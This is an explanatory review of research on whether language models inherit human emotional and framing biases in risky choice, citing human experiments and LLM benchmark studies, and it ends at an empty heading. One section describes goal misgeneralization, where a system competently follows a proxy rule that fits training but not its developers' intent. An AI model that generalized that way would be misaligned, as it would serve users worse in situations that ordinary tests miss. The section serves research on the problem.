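# Inherited Human Emotional Biases and Misgeneralization in Language Models

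## What are emotional biases, and what would it mean for a model to inherit them?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus written mostly by people, including novels, news, forum arguments, court judgments and diaries. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, or alignment training, developers train the base model further on instructions, human preferences and rewards until it behaves as an assistant, as ChatGPT and Claude do.

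An emotional bias is a systematic change in judgment or choice caused by an emotion that carries no information about the decision. For example, someone might turn down a good investment because she has just watched a horror film. Psychologists and economists have spent more than forty years documenting how fear, anger and even small changes of wording alter people's decisions when the facts stay the same. A language model trained on text written by people with these biases may learn them too. This possibility concerns only the model's choices, since it could reproduce the decisions of frightened people whether or not it feels anything.

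### Why text prediction rewards learning how frightened people decide

During pretraining, a language model receives a penalty of −log p for each prediction, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is small when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The model can lower it by using anything in the earlier text that helps predict the later text, and the emotional state of a narrator or character often helps.

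Suppose a model is trained on stories in which a broker phones a character to ask whether she wants to sell her shares. In this example, with invented numbers, half of the characters are frightened because they have just been in a car crash. Frightened characters sell 70% of the time, and calm ones sell 40% of the time. A model that ignores emotion can do no better than predict a 55% chance of a sale every time, which gives an average log loss of 0.688 (using natural logarithms). A model that tracks emotion predicts 70% for frightened characters and 40% for calm ones, and its average loss is 0.642, about 7% lower. Training applies the same small pressure to track emotion wherever a feeling precedes a decision in the text.

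The mutual information between emotion and choice measures how much knowing a person's emotion reduces uncertainty about what they will choose. It is zero only if frightened and calm people choose alike. So the more emotion distorts human decisions, the more a text predictor can improve its predictions by learning the distortion.

A model can predict what a frightened person would do without deciding like one, just as a novelist can write a convincing coward without being one. If frightened people sell their shares 70% of the time, a base model that predicts a sale 70% of the time is forecasting accurately. A problem would arise if a user asked an assistant for its own best recommendation about some shares, and the assistant recommended selling more often because the conversation happened to open with a car crash.

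What people write about human behavior also differs from how people behave. Fiction exaggerates fear, and textbooks describe biases in their cleanest form. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models copy the human behavior described in their training text even when the text labels it a bias. A frightened investor portrayed by a model could therefore be more timid than any real one, and comparisons with human data have to allow for that.

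### When a change in choice counts as a bias

Psychologists distinguish two ways that emotion enters a decision. Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, describe integral affect as feeling that is relevant to the choice at hand, such as the regret a gambler expects to feel if she loses. Incidental affect comes from somewhere else, such as a film, the weather or a stressful exam, and should have no bearing on the choice. Integral affect can be excessive or mistaken, but incidental affect gives a cleaner test of bias because an experimenter can choose a source that has nothing to do with the options.

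The test itself takes one line. Let the task be the full description of the options, with their payoffs and probabilities, and let the emotion be whatever emotional material comes before it. If that material says nothing about the outcomes of any option, then

P(choice | task, emotion) = P(choice | task).

A decision-maker should pick each option equally often with and without irrelevant emotional material. Suppose a model must choose between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, which has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 = $50. The model takes the gamble in 80 runs out of 100 after reading a paragraph about coral reefs, but in only 50 out of 100 after a paragraph about a house fire. The fire has no bearing on the gamble, so the 30-point drop is the bias. The comparison uses a neutral paragraph instead of no paragraph because extra text of any kind can change a model's answers a little.

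A person can pass the test without maximizing expected value. Someone who always takes the $40 passes, because what she has just read doesn't change her choice. Her steady dislike of risk is a preference rather than a bias.

An emotion's influence on a judgment is a bias only when the emotion is uninformative, and often it is informative. If a user writes in a panic that the kitchen smells of gas, her panic is evidence of danger. Suppose that 1% of messages about odd smells involve real danger, that people in real danger sound panicked 60% of the time, and that people in no danger sound panicked 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the panic raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 11%, and an assistant that ignored it would give worse advice. The same emotion can be uninformative about another question in the same message. If the user asks in the next line how to split her pension between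 stocks and bonds, her panic is almost no evidence about the right split.

A harder objection is that emotions may change what a person wants. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, describe two positions from the human literature. The first is that emotion overrides deliberation and makes choices less coherent. The second is that emotion shifts a person's preferences, and her choices remain consistent with her new preferences. If the second position is right, a frightened person who takes the sure $40 has made no mistake, given what she wants at that moment.

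This objection has some force for people, though there is evidence against it. Lerner and Keltner review experiments in which people used their current mood to judge how satisfied they were with life as a whole, but stopped once they attributed the mood to something irrelevant, such as the weather. People who drop an influence when they notice it were probably not expressing a new preference. The objection is even weaker for an assistant, because it chooses on behalf of someone whose goals do not change when a paragraph about a house fire appears earlier in the prompt.

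### Framing, loss aversion and how much emotion is in them

Some human biases are emotional by definition. If an experimenter frightens one group but not another, and the two groups then value the same lottery differently, the bias is the effect of fear. Others, such as the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, have no obvious emotional content. Two of the most famous biases in economics fall between these two kinds, and both come up often in research on language models.

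Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the best-known example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read these options:

- Program A saves 200 people.
- Program B has a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody.

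A second group, of 155, read these:

- Under Program C, 400 people die.
- Program D has a one-third probability that nobody dies and a two-thirds probability that all 600 die.

A and C are the same program, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and B and D are the same gamble. All four have the same expected value, since a one-third chance of saving all 600 saves 200 on average. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure program, and only 22% of the second group did. This is a framing effect, a change in choice when the same outcomes are described differently. The test for emotional bias has the same structure, but it varies emotion instead of wording.

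The effect still appears in recent data. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) gave 780 Americans a pandemic version of the problem with every number multiplied by a thousand. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the sure program) to 6 (strongly prefer the gamble), the average answer was 2.80 when the options described lives saved and 3.61 when they described deaths. These raw averages are a better guide than the paper's regression analysis, which found no framing effect but appears to have estimated the gap for a person scoring zero on every emotion scale, which is impossible because the scales start at one.

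A natural explanation for this framing effect is that "400 people die" produces dread and "saves 200 people" does not. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) observed that nearly all theories of risky choice treat it as a calculation based on how desirable and likely the outcomes are. It argued more generally that feelings at the moment of decision also drive behavior, sometimes against the person's own calculation. In a 2006 brain-imaging study, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found more activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional processing, when people chose in line with the frame.

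The rival explanation doesn't involve emotion. David Mandel, in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), pointed out that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, A really is better than C. When he specified exact numbers, the framing effect largely disappeared. A model that shows a framing effect might therefore have learned either an emotional reaction to death or an ordinary habit of reading numbers in English, and we can't tell which from the disease problem alone.

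Loss aversion raises the same difficulty, and researchers also disagree about whether the average person has it. Loss aversion means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. Its usual measure is lambda, the weight given to losses divided by the weight given to gains. Someone with a lambda of 1 treats a $10 loss and a $10 gain as equal and opposite. In the simplest version of the theory, a person accepts a coin-flip bet only if the possible gain is more than lambda times the possible loss.

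The standard estimate of loss aversion is a lambda of 2.25, meaning that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman reported it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) as the median for 25 graduate students. At that value, a person would accept a coin flip that could lose $10 only if it could win more than $22.50. Later estimates collected by Yechiam and Tarabeih are lower. Brown and colleagues averaged 150 studies and got 1.96, which reduces the required gain to $19.60. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies, or $13.10. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed the data of Brown and colleagues, using only lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering of the items, and got 1.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss aversion.

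Much of the disagreement over loss aversion is about experimental design. Many studies offer gains of up to about $40 but losses of only up to $20. A $10 loss is then in the middle of the range of losses, while a $10 gain is near the bottom of the range of gains. People who judge each amount against the others they have seen will look loss averse even if they don't inherently weigh losses more heavily than gains. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed in 2015 that changing the two ranges could make loss aversion disappear or reverse.

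This makes it unclear which human benchmark to use when testing a model. A lambda of 2 would match the textbooks and the older averages, while a lambda near 1 would match Yechiam and Zeif's reading of how people behave when the lotteries are symmetric. Either value would be little evidence about emotion, although Tak and colleagues cite one experiment in which incidental fear made people more sensitive to losses. A change in lambda after the model reads a frightening text would be better evidence of emotional bias than a high lambda on its own.

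### What fear and anger do to people's risk-taking

Early researchers sorted emotions by valence, or whether they feel good or bad. In a much-cited 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories written to put them in a good or bad mood, then asked them to estimate how many Americans die each year of various causes. Readers of the unpleasant stories gave higher estimates. Researchers now use a very similar design with language models, giving them emotional text and then asking an unrelated question.

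Lerner and Keltner thought valence, or whether an emotion feels good or bad, was too crude to predict how the emotion affects judgment. Fear and anger both feel bad, but they involve opposite readings of the situation, which psychologists call appraisals. Fear goes with uncertainty and a sense that circumstances are in control, while anger goes with certainty about what happened and a sense that people can do something about it. Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry an emotion's appraisals over to the next thing they judge. If so, fearful people should see more risk and angry people less. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) also uses appraisals of certainty and control to explain how anger affects risk perception, and adds that the effect may be especially strong when the risk involves redressing or deterring a wrong.

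Their first test, in 2000, used questionnaires to measure how prone 97 undergraduates were to fear and to anger. The students then estimated annual deaths from 12 causes, including strokes, floods and brain cancer, given the figure of 50,000 for car accidents as a reference point. Students prone to fear tended to be prone to anger as well (a correlation of 0.48), so each trait had to be held constant to test the effect of the other. With this adjustment, students more prone to fear gave higher estimates and those more prone to anger gave lower ones. Both results were only just statistically significant by the usual threshold, and the design could not show that the emotions caused the estimates.

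Most later work, including most work on models, cites Lerner and Keltner's larger follow-up, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), which had four experiments. In one, 75 students answered the disease problem. Under both wordings, the fearful students tended to favor the sure program and the angry ones the gamble. In two others, with 601 and 118 participants, people estimated their own chances of experiencing various good and bad events, such as marrying someone wealthy or having a heart attack. Fearful people were pessimistic, while angry people were optimistic, closer to happy people than to fearful ones. The last experiment induced the emotions instead of measuring them as traits, and the same difference appeared.

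Nobody published a direct replication for two decades. When Lu and colleagues prepared theirs, they noticed that some of the original p-values (the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect) were 0.055 and 0.08, and that the original authors had counted these as support by using one-tailed tests. Their own study repeated the first three experiments with a sample larger than any of the originals. The results were mixed:

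- Angrier people preferred riskier programs. One extra point on the four-point anger scale went with 0.42 of a point on the six-point preference scale, after allowing for fear and happiness. The simple correlation was weak, at 0.10.
- Fearful people did not prefer safer programs. The coefficient was −0.08, and its confidence interval ran from −0.23 to 0.08.
- Fearful people were more pessimistic about their futures and angry people more optimistic, as in 2001. For bad events taken alone, though, angry people were pessimistic too, which is what the old valence theory predicts.

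Lu and colleagues also studied hope. Hope feels good but involves low certainty and little control, so on Lerner and Keltner's account it should be associated with pessimism about ambiguous events, as fear is. It was instead associated with optimism. The fear and anger patterns may be partly real while the explanation for them is wrong.

Lu and colleagues measured stable traits but did not repeat the experiment that induced emotions. For research on models, this is the replication's most important gap, because a frightening paragraph in a prompt corresponds to induced fear rather than a lifelong anxious temperament.

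Other experiments did induce emotion and paid participants real money. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez, in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk* (2010), used a writing task to make participants fearful or angry. The fearful group avoided risk more than the angry group in lotteries, as expected, but substantially less when the risk came from another person's unpredictable behavior. So the claim that fear makes people cautious holds, at best, for certain kinds of risk.

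Meta-analyses, which statistically combine many experiments, show the direction of emotions' effects on risk-taking but give only rough estimates of their size. Tak and colleagues summarize three of them as showing that fear and anxiety tend to lower risk-taking while anger tends to raise it, with results that vary by task. One, by Wake and colleagues (2020), combined 136 effects from 68 samples and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in caution between people. That average combines results for clinical anxiety and induced fear, and the effects were larger in clinically anxious people.

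Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025) raise the strongest doubts about induced fear in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*. They ran a careful version of the experiment with 186 students, each of whom watched one of three videos and then did a short writing task about it. The control video showed the Great Barrier Reef. The fear video was a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor. The third video was a compilation of real news reports about the BSE ("mad cow") crisis of the 1990s, which Masters and colleagues expected to cause a mixture of emotions, as real events do.

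The students then valued two lotteries, each paying £12 or nothing. The chance of winning was 50% in the risky lottery and unknown to the students in the ambiguous one. For each lottery, a student made 25 choices between playing it and taking a guaranteed sum, which rose with each choice. The sum at which she switched to the money showed how much she valued the lottery. Students were paid according to one of their choices. The table shows the average change in value compared with the control video, in pounds, with p-values in brackets.

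| Video and lottery | All students | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear film, risky | −0.16 (0.53) | −0.49 (0.18) | +0.04 (0.90) |
| Fear film, ambiguous | −0.42 (0.11) | −0.76 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.37) |
| BSE news, risky | −0.48 (0.07) | −0.91 (0.03) | −0.10 (0.77) |
| BSE news, ambiguous | −0.59 (0.03) | −1.18 (0.006) | −0.11 (0.76) |

The film raised reported fear by about 2.2 points on a nine-point scale, the largest change in any emotion under any video. Across all students, though, it had no significant effect on either lottery. The news reports raised fear by less than half as much but had the larger effect. Only men responded to either video.

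Masters and colleagues then checked whether the students who became more frightened valued the lotteries less, and found that they did not. Among men, the link between a rise in fear and the value of the lottery was close to zero. Women reported a bigger rise in fear than men but valued the lotteries much as before. In the film group, men's valuations instead tracked a loss of low-energy pleasant emotion (roughly, calm), and this loss accounted for nearly all of the effect on the risky lottery. No measured emotion explained the effect of the news reports.

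One experiment of this size cannot overturn the earlier research. After exclusions there were about 55 students per video, and by a rough calculation an experiment with groups that small would miss an effect as large as the meta-analytic average about a third of the time. Masters and colleagues call their analysis of individual emotions exploratory. Other studies also raise doubts, however. A well-known 2015 experiment found that fear made financial professionals more averse to risk, and two later teams, working with different kinds of participants, failed to reproduce that result.

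I don't think these findings support a single rule. There is fairly good evidence that fearful people expect worse futures, and the replication and the meta-analyses support the claim that angry people take somewhat more risk. It is much less certain that a passing fright makes the average person turn down a good lottery, and where the effect exists it is modest. A model that refused every gamble after one frightening paragraph would look more like a frightened character in a story than the average laboratory participant.

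### Misgeneralization, and what "inherited" has to mean

A bias of this kind may also be an instance of a failure that AI safety researchers call misgeneralization, in which a system behaves competently in new situations but follows a rule that fits its training and isn't the one its developers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the program still avoided the obstacles skillfully but went to the right-hand end, often passing the coin on the way. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training, and the program had learned to go to the end.

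This differs from an ordinary error because the program is still competent. A program that fell into the first pit would simply have failed to generalize. Shah, Varma and colleagues stressed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the developers' reward is correct. Here, the developers were right to reward the coin, but the two rules led to the same behavior in the training levels.

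Similarly, the rules "recommend what serves the user" and "recommend what a person in this emotional state would choose" lead to the same answer in most conversations, because most contain no strong and irrelevant emotion. An assistant that had learned the second rule would seem to work correctly until such an emotion appeared, and ordinary tests seldom include one. For a base model, the second rule is hardly an error, because its developers trained it to predict what people in a given state would write.

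Calling a model's emotional bias inherited involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that people show the bias, which for the effect of induced fear on lottery choices is less settled than papers on language models usually assume. The second is that the model shows the same bias, in the same direction and under the same conditions, when the emotional material is irrelevant and nobody has asked it to play a frightened character. The third, and the easiest to take for granted, is that the bias comes from pretraining. It could instead come from post-training, where human raters may reward gentle, cautious replies to distressed users. A model could extend that caution to lotteries without having learned from its corpus how frightened people gamble. Showing that the model chooses as people do cannot rule this out. Researchers would have to compare base models with the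 assistants built from them, or run experiments that change the training text.

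## Do models show framing effects and loss aversion?

The easiest way to test whether a model's choices shift as people's do uses no emotional text. Researchers give the model a problem whose wording reliably changes people's answers, such as the disease problem, and see whether the model's answers change too. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), and found a framing effect on the classic problems. That result is now mostly of historical interest. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that another human-like mistake, falling for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, appeared as models grew larger and then mostly disappeared in chat models.

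### Why famous problems make poor tests

The disease problem appears in textbooks, lecture notes and many papers, usually with the percentages of people who chose each program and an explanation of why the two versions are equivalent. A model trained on that text could seem biased because it repeats the answers of the students in the 1981 study, or unbiased because it recognizes the problem and gives the consistent answer that textbooks recommend. Neither answer would reliably show how the model treats a user's own decision.

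One remedy is to keep the problem's structure but change the story. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four scenarios. One is still a disease outbreak with 600 people at risk, but the others involve a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of city equipment in the path of a storm, and a wildfire threatening 600 hectares. The safe option always keeps a third for certain, and the risky option keeps everything or nothing. In two scenarios, the chance of keeping everything is one in three, so the two options have equal expected values. In the other two, the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%.

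Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. Six models answered every version 30 times, in a new conversation each time and without reasoning step by step. The table shows how often they chose the safe option and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points. The last column shows the gap when the models could first read four short cards with more details about the options.

| Model | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Gap | Gap with four cards |
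|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

All six models shifted in the same direction as people, and four shifted further than Tversky and Kahneman's students, whose gap was 50 points. The models' choices were also more uniform than people's. Under the gain wording, more than a quarter of the 1981 students gambled, while four of the six models almost never did. Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same scenarios to 198 students of their own and found a gap of only 19 points in decisions made after reading one card or none. This comparison is rough because the students saw each topic in only one wording and always answered the gain scenarios first.

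The cards reduced the gap in five models, but this is weak evidence that information counteracts framing effects. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the risky option, which would push a model toward the safe choice under either wording. Some also restated the outcomes in the opposite terms, which would correct a model that read the numbers as minimums. Part of the original gap may therefore come from reading the numbers this way, a habit Mandel described.

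Removing the story entirely has a larger effect. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found framing effects in scenarios written in words, then converted the scenarios to pure mathematics and had the models calculate the expected values themselves. GPT-4o and o3 then judged the two options equivalent every time, for both gains and losses. Inability to do the arithmetic therefore can't explain GPT-4o's 41-point gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios. Payne's test is easy, though, because the instruction to calculate expected values tells the model which method to use, and a user asking about a wildfire gives no such instruction.

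### Framing in reasoning models and in advice

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering. Such models may do the relevant calculation without being told to. Ge and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. According to Chandramouli and Gernand's summary of the results, conversational models were sensitive to the frame but reasoning models were not.

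Advice is harder to make consistent. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 new scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In each, someone is considering a consequential step, such as a treatment or an investment. One version of the prompt gives the chance of success, for example 60%, and another gives the matching chance of failure, 40%. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

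The recommendation changed in 32.4% of the 6,644 comparisons. GPT-4o mini was the least consistent, at 63.3%, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, also changed about a third of their answers (33.4% and 32.6%). Only 42 comparisons reversed between yes and no. The most common change, with 1,301 cases, was from uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success to no when it gave the chance of failure. In a smaller test with three of the models, changing the frame altered answers much more often than repeating the same prompt did. Rewriting the probability in a standard form cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

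These models became more cautious under the loss wording, whereas in the disease problem the loss wording makes people and models gamble. The two results are compatible because psychologists distinguish two kinds of framing, and people show both effects. The disease problem describes both a sure option and a gamble as losses. Zhang and colleagues describe a single option by its failures, which makes it look worse. Similarly, shoppers prefer beef labeled 75% lean to the same beef labeled 25% fat.

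This may also explain why reasoning helps in one case and not the other. A reasoning model can calculate that the two disease programs have the same expected outcome, but it can't calculate whether a 40% chance of failure is too high for a change of career, so the wording can still change its answer.

The largest test of wording is harder to interpret. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a life-or-death vote between options A and B. In the first prompt, anyone who chooses A is guaranteed to survive, but those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second prompt, those who choose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. The rules are the same except in an exact tie.

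Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second. Mistral's three models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. Anthropic's 14 Claude models did the same, excluding the quarter or more of their answers that were refusals or otherwise unusable. DeepSeek's three models increased their choice of B only from 25% to 35%.

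A shift of 64.5 points is very large, but it isn't clearly irrational, because the best choice depends on what other people will do. If everyone reads a prompt that draws attention to universal survival, each reader has more reason to expect others to choose B, which makes B safer. Readers of the second prompt also have to work out for themselves that A guarantees survival. Wang and Zhang contrast individual with collective survival rather than gains with losses, and they have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Their experiment is strong evidence that wording affects nearly every family of models, but much weaker evidence that the models inherited a human bias.

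### How gains and losses are supposed to feel

Loss aversion could appear in how bad a loss feels compared with how good an equal gain feels, in people's choices, or in both. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, measured both in nine post-trained models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3, and also report feeling ratings from one base model. Each rating prompt described a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, or losing, a sum between £0.20 and £12. The model then rated how it would feel about that win or loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These ratings show only how a model expresses amounts of money in terms of feelings.

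Marks and Vollberg summarized each model's ratings with a power-law value function, a standard way of describing how the impact of money grows with the amount. For a gain or loss of x pounds, the rating is

v(gain of x) = β<sub>gain</sub> · x<sup>ρ<sub>gain</sub></sup>

v(loss of x) = −β<sub>loss</sub> · x<sup>ρ<sub>loss</sub></sup>

The scale β is the size of the rating at £1, and the exponent ρ controls how quickly ratings grow with the amount of money. If ρ is 1, ten times the money produces ten times the rating, while a ρ close to 0 means the amount hardly affects the rating. The standard estimate from human choices is 0.88, at which ten times the money has about 7.6 times the impact.

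When the models rated one outcome per prompt, their exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. GPT-5 nano had an exponent of 0.16 for gains, so it rated a £10 win only 45% higher than a £1 win. GPT-4o mini gave ratings near +48 for almost any gain and −30 for almost any loss. People's sensitivity to money also falls as amounts grow, but far less steeply.

Contrary to what loss aversion predicts, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. For sums up to £2, it rated gains roughly four times as strongly as losses. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which rated losses more strongly than gains below about £2 and less strongly above it. People who did a similar rating task in an earlier experiment rated gains and losses about equally, so the models did not match that human result either.

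Both patterns depended heavily on how Marks and Vollberg asked for the ratings. They ran GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 in two further conditions. In one, the model could see its earlier ratings, and in the other it rated all the outcomes in one prompt. The ratings below come from the fitted curves.

| Model and condition | £1 gain | £10 gain | £1 loss | £10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, one per prompt | 27 | 39 | −23 | −34 |
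| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings visible | 21 | 46 | −16 | −46 |
| GPT-5 nano, all together | 2 | 15 | −2 | −15 |
| Kimi K2.5, one per prompt | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings visible | 11 | 40 | −12 | −42 |
| Kimi K2.5, all together | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |

With all the outcomes in one prompt, ratings became almost proportional to money, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98. The advantage of gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and slightly reversed in Kimi K2.5. A second experiment, on stock price movements, also produced steep curves when outcomes were rated separately and nearly straight lines when they were rated together.

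Part of this straightening is just GPT-5 nano repeating the amounts as ratings, which it did in 25 of its 30 runs with all the outcomes shown together. It gave +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing £12. The condition with earlier ratings visible is better evidence that comparison matters, because the model still rated one outcome at a time. Ratings also straightened in that condition, but only partly.

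### Loss aversion in choices

In the choice task, the models picked between a 50:50 gamble and a sure amount. In the trials that measured loss aversion, the gamble was to win one sum or lose another, and the sure amount was £0. The models' loss-aversion coefficients (lambda) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the textbook human value of 2.25.

Even that range overstates how much the models differ. The lowest value is from GPT-4o mini, which took the gamble on more than half of the trials where gambling had the lower expected value. None of the decision-making models fitted the choices of Llama 4 Maverick well, and it has the highest value. The other seven lambdas lie between 1.03 and 1.19. At 1.19, a chooser would accept a coin flip that could lose £10 if it could win more than £11.90.

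The models therefore lack the loss aversion that textbooks attribute to people. It is less certain that they differ from actual people, for whom Yechiam and Zeif estimated a lambda of 1.07 in symmetric lotteries. None of the models had a lambda near 2, the value expected of a model that had learned the textbook account and applied it to its own choices.

Most of the models were still mildly cautious. When the gamble and the sure amount had equal expected values, all but one model usually chose the sure amount. This consistent risk aversion is a preference rather than a bias, and its strength seems to vary between models. Eric Jing Du and colleagues tested models on drone navigation, investment and medical triage, and found that a model that took more risk in one task tended to take more in the others (University of Florida, *AI with attitude?*, 2026).

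Marks and Vollberg also checked whether the models' feeling ratings helped to explain their choices, and found that they mostly didn't. A formula that valued each option by the model's own ratings usually predicted its choices worse than one based on money. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 when its earlier ratings were visible, but even then a money-based formula fitted separately to each run did slightly better. A model can therefore rate a £5 win as nearly as thrilling as a £10 win and still choose between gambles largely by expected value.

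### The base-model result

The stronger ratings for gains could come from post-training, which rewards agreeable and positive language. Marks and Vollberg tested this on Llama 3.1 405B, a base model. It showed the same pattern, with a scale of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses and an exponent of about 0.07. Its predicted rating was +41 for a £5 gain and −32 for a £5 loss.

They suggest that the pattern reflects word frequency. Positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in many languages, even though bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones. A model that learns about feelings from text might learn the positive tone of the writing instead of how strongly people react to events. If so, the asymmetry shows that a bias inherited from human text is not necessarily a human bias.

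The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one base model, which the provider withdrew before the main experiment, so nobody can repeat the test through that service. The prompts were an older version with missing spaces and no explicit statement that the odds were 50%. The model just repeated the amount in 191 of about 4,600 usable ratings, though the asymmetry remained without them. Marks and Vollberg didn't measure how often the training text describes gains and losses in strong terms, and they call the result preliminary. The result makes it unlikely that post-training alone created the asymmetry, but it has no bearing on loss aversion in choices.

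### Learning from experience

In all of these experiments, the prompt describes the payoffs. In decisions from experience, people choose repeatedly and learn the payoffs from the results, and they tend to choose as if rare events were even rarer than they are. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran four such tasks with 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant made 100 choices between options A and B, and saw what both had paid after each choice. In some runs, the models received the full history in every prompt, while in others they had it only as a running conversation.

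| Option A | Option B | People choosing B | Models choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 90% chance of +1, 10% chance of −10 | 71% | 74–90% |
| Always 0 | 90% chance of −1, 10% chance of +10 | 28% | 14–49% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 8 or 0, paying whenever A pays | 91% | 59–96% |
| 6 or 0, equally likely | 9 or 0, paying whenever A doesn't | 65% | 50–61% |

In the first task, option B loses 0.1 per round on average, and in the second it gains 0.1. On average, both people and models preferred the worse option, because the rare payoff of −10 or +10 had too little influence on their choices.

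The models and people differed in how they chose from one round to the next. The models mostly picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round. That rule matched 78% to 91% of their choices, depending on the model and how it received the history, but only 67% of people's. In the first task, B does better than A in 90% of rounds, so anyone who follows the last result will choose B about 90% of the time. The models' apparent neglect of rare events therefore comes from ignoring everything except the latest result.

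People's choices also showed two patterns that the models' choices lacked. A surprise made people more likely to switch, even when it should have encouraged them to stay. In the first task, people who had chosen the safe option switched to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, but 48% of the time after seeing it win 1. People's sensitivity to a rare event dipped for about three rounds and then slowly rose again, as though they felt that another was due. The models reacted strongly in the next round and had almost stopped reacting by the round after that.

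These models are old and small by current standards, and newer ones may use the history better. Even so, two decision-makers can show the same average bias for unrelated reasons, so an experiment that compares only the averages cannot support the claim that a model inherited its bias from humans.

### Preferring things as they are

Status quo bias is a preference for existing arrangements over equally good alternatives. In *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested chatbots for this bias. The models supported a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

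The design described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) is stronger than those headline figures suggest. The policy part used 24 dilemmas in which a climate measure conflicts with another goal, such as protecting wildlife. Six chatbots answered each dilemma with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once for a new policy and once for an existing one, giving 28,800 answers. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy, it advised against repealing it. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers. However, advice about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias.

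Economists often attribute status quo bias in people to loss aversion, since giving up what one has feels like a loss. That explanation fits the models poorly because they show little loss aversion in gambles. At least two other explanations are possible. An existing policy has usually survived some scrutiny, and repealing it has drawbacks of its own, so a modest preference for keeping it may be sensible even when the prompt mentions neither.

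A habit of answering "no" could also produce this pattern. In the turbine example, "no" to introducing the pause and "no" to repealing it both preserve the status quo. Models do seem to have such habits. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments on moral dilemmas in which models favored inaction more than people did. The models' answers, unlike people's, also depended on whether the question called for a yes or a no.

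### Which human biases the models share

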